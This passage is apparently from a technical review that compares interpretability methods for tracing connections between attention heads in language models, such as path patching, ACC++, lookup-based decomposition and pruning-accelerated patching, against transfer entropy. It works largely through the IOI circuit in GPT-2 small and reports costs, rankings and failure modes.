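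Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast prompt. On the task of naming a later year, a contrast prompt ending in "01" left the heads' contributions almost unchanged, while one ending in "00" made the task-specific heads less important. But their own method also required choosing a contrast prompt to separate those heads from the generic ones.

### Tracing what changes a head's attention

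Franco and Crovella look for contributions that a particular receiver reads. They use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side. In GPT-2 small, there are at most 64 pairs for each head. Leaving out biases and rescaling, the attention score is a sum over the pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

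An earlier paper, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), used the same decomposition to draw a graph of the IOI heads. Intervening on the connections in this graph generally affected performance on the task.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the approach in a method called ACC++. For the query side, it works as follows:

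1. Choose a head and a pair of positions where its attention weight is high.
2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's 64 directions.
3. Use integrated gradients to rank the resulting pieces by how much each one raises the attention weight.
4. Remove pieces from the top of the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold.

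For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of positions the head can attend to, or about 0.18 at the 14th token. The key side works the same way. The search then repeats these steps for each head found.

Because the attention score is a sum, the method can calculate the effect of each removal without another forward pass. This is in effect an intervention on one head's attention weights with the rest of its input held fixed, so it is much closer to path patching than a correlation is. But it removes a contribution completely instead of replacing it with a contrast value, so it also counts signals that are the same on every prompt. A change in attention also may not change the model's answer.

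The 2025 version chose directions and components separately and approximated the softmax with a linear measure. Correcting both reduced the average size of an IOI graph from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues report that the new graphs overlap highly with circuits from path patching, about as much as the 2025 version's graphs did. Removing the selected signals affected IOI performance more than removing random ones.

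ACC++ explains where a head attends but not what enters through the head's values. Even if it worked perfectly, its shortlist could therefore omit the connections from induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 to the S-inhibition heads' values.

ACC++ has the advantage of producing a separate graph for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the graphs fell into groups that depended strongly on the order of the names. Averaging patching effects or transfer entropy over all IOI prompts could hide a connection that the model uses for only one name order.

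### The lookup-based decomposition

Chen and colleagues follow all three routes. They treat attention heads and feed-forward networks as lookups in which scores select values, and they fix the selections to those made on the prompt. They can then divide the credit by route and rank the earlier heads that feed each receiver in the IOI circuit.

The table compares their rankings with four groups of connections that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. It gives the share of cases in which the expected type of sender appeared, then its median rank without and with the layer 0 heads.

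| Connection | Appeared | Median rank | With layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 98% | 3 | 7 |

These are the most direct results for any of the methods because they test connections by route, not just heads. But they don't show how many other connections would also make the shortlist. A median rank of 3 means that at least two other heads typically ranked higher.

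Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a large contribution can be causally unnecessary, and their layer 0 results illustrate why. Heads in layer 0 ranked high on nearly every prompt, including control prompts in which no name repeats. They suggest that these heads act like a constant that the model adds whatever the task. The control prompts helped to separate these heads from the others. Among the contributors to the S-inhibition heads, the share of credit when no name repeated fell by 95% for head 3.0 and 92% for head 5.5, but rose by 25% for head 1.8, which is not in the circuit.

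No such control was available for the later-year task. With layer 0 components left out, at least one member of each expected group ranked in the top four, but ranks varied widely within the groups. The six heads that path patching had identified as feeding the feed-forward network in layer 8 ranked from 2 to 31 out of 60. A shortlist of the ten highest-ranked components would have included only three of them.

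Chen and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict the results of interventions on ordinary text. For each of up to 156 components in five Pythia models, they added up its influence on the attention scores of all later heads. They then removed its output from those heads' inputs and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between this total influence and the drop in prediction quality ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 across the models. Transfer entropy lacks this kind of test. However, the test assesses all of a component's connections to later heads together, not individually. Chen and colleagues also chose five components per layer to span the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation.

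### Pruning heads before path patching

Another way to save compute is to discard whole heads before testing any connections. *APP*, short for accelerated path patching, borrows a pruning method that engineers use to make models smaller. Ordinary pruning scores combine the size of a head's weights with its activity, and they often discard heads that matter only for a particular task. The paper's contrastive version multiplies the weights by the difference in activity between clean and contrast prompts:

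$$\text{importance} = \lvert W \rvert \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{contrast}} \rVert_2$$

Some heads matter for a task even though their activity is similar on both prompts, so the method keeps any head that either version selects. It then runs path patching among the heads it kept. Across four models and five tasks, this cut compute by 60% to 93%.

On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, pruning kept 54 of the 144 heads, including 19 of the 21 that full path patching had selected. If those 54 were spread evenly over the layers, about 1,340 of the 9,504 head pairs would remain to test. The final circuit had 19 heads, 18 of which were among the 21 selected by full path patching.

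Results were less consistent in other models. In GPT-2 Large, the method recovered only 48% of the IOI heads, though every head it selected was in the full circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 74%, but almost half of the heads it selected were not in the full circuit. Pruning a head permanently removes it and all its connections. If pruning keeps 90% of the important heads and the losses are independent, it keeps both ends of only 81% of the connections between important heads.

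### Comparison with transfer entropy

| Method | Cost | Task and contrast prompt | Direction and route | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | One forward pass per text, then estimation and shuffling for every pair | Neither | Direction from layer order; route not identified | Common input, senders that copy others, poor summaries of outputs |
| Edge attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Both | Sender to receiver, by route | Saturation, cancellation |
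| Composition scores | No passes | Neither | Sender to receiver, by route | Connections the model never uses |
| Information flow routes | One forward pass per prompt | Neither, but a contrast removes generic heads | Earlier to later layers, with attention fixed | Large contributions that the receiver ignores |
| Attention-causal communication | One forward pass per prompt | A prediction to explain, but no contrast | Sender to receiver, through queries and keys | Missing value connections, changes that don't reach the answer |
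| Lookup-based decomposition | One forward pass per prompt | A target token; a contrast helps with layer 0 | Sender to receiver, by route | Constant contributions from early layers |
| Pruning, then path patching | 7 to 40% of the compute for full path patching | Both | Sender to receiver, from path patching | Important heads lost before testing |

Transfer entropy may not need the least compute of these methods. Recording the model takes little compute, but a permutation test strict enough for 9,504 pairs needs about 190,000 shuffles for each pair. When a suitable contrast prompt exists, attribution patching is a better first choice because it estimates the same kind of effect path patching will measure. Without one, the lookup-based decomposition has the best evidence for individual connections.

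Transfer entropy might still help to summarise a model's behaviour over many ordinary texts, because it doesn't need a right answer or a contrast. Other methods can do this too. Ferrando and Voita computed contributions in Llama 2 over 1,000 general sentences, and Chen and colleagues scored their components on 1,000 sentences.

Transfer entropy can also detect nonlinear dependence that a gradient misses. If B rises whenever A moves away from its average in either direction, the gradient is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its average over prompts can therefore be zero, while a well-estimated transfer entropy is positive. But patching A and recording the change in B would also detect this dependence. Covering every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 26,400 patched passes for 200 prompt pairs.

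Gradients and decompositions are less useful as alternatives to transfer entropy in generated text, because an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the random choice of a token and a decomposition of a single forward pass ends before that choice. Testing a head's influence on later steps directly requires generating the text many times, with and without a change to that head. Transfer entropy across generation steps could help choose which heads to test, although two heads that respond to the same words would still score high even if neither influenced the other.
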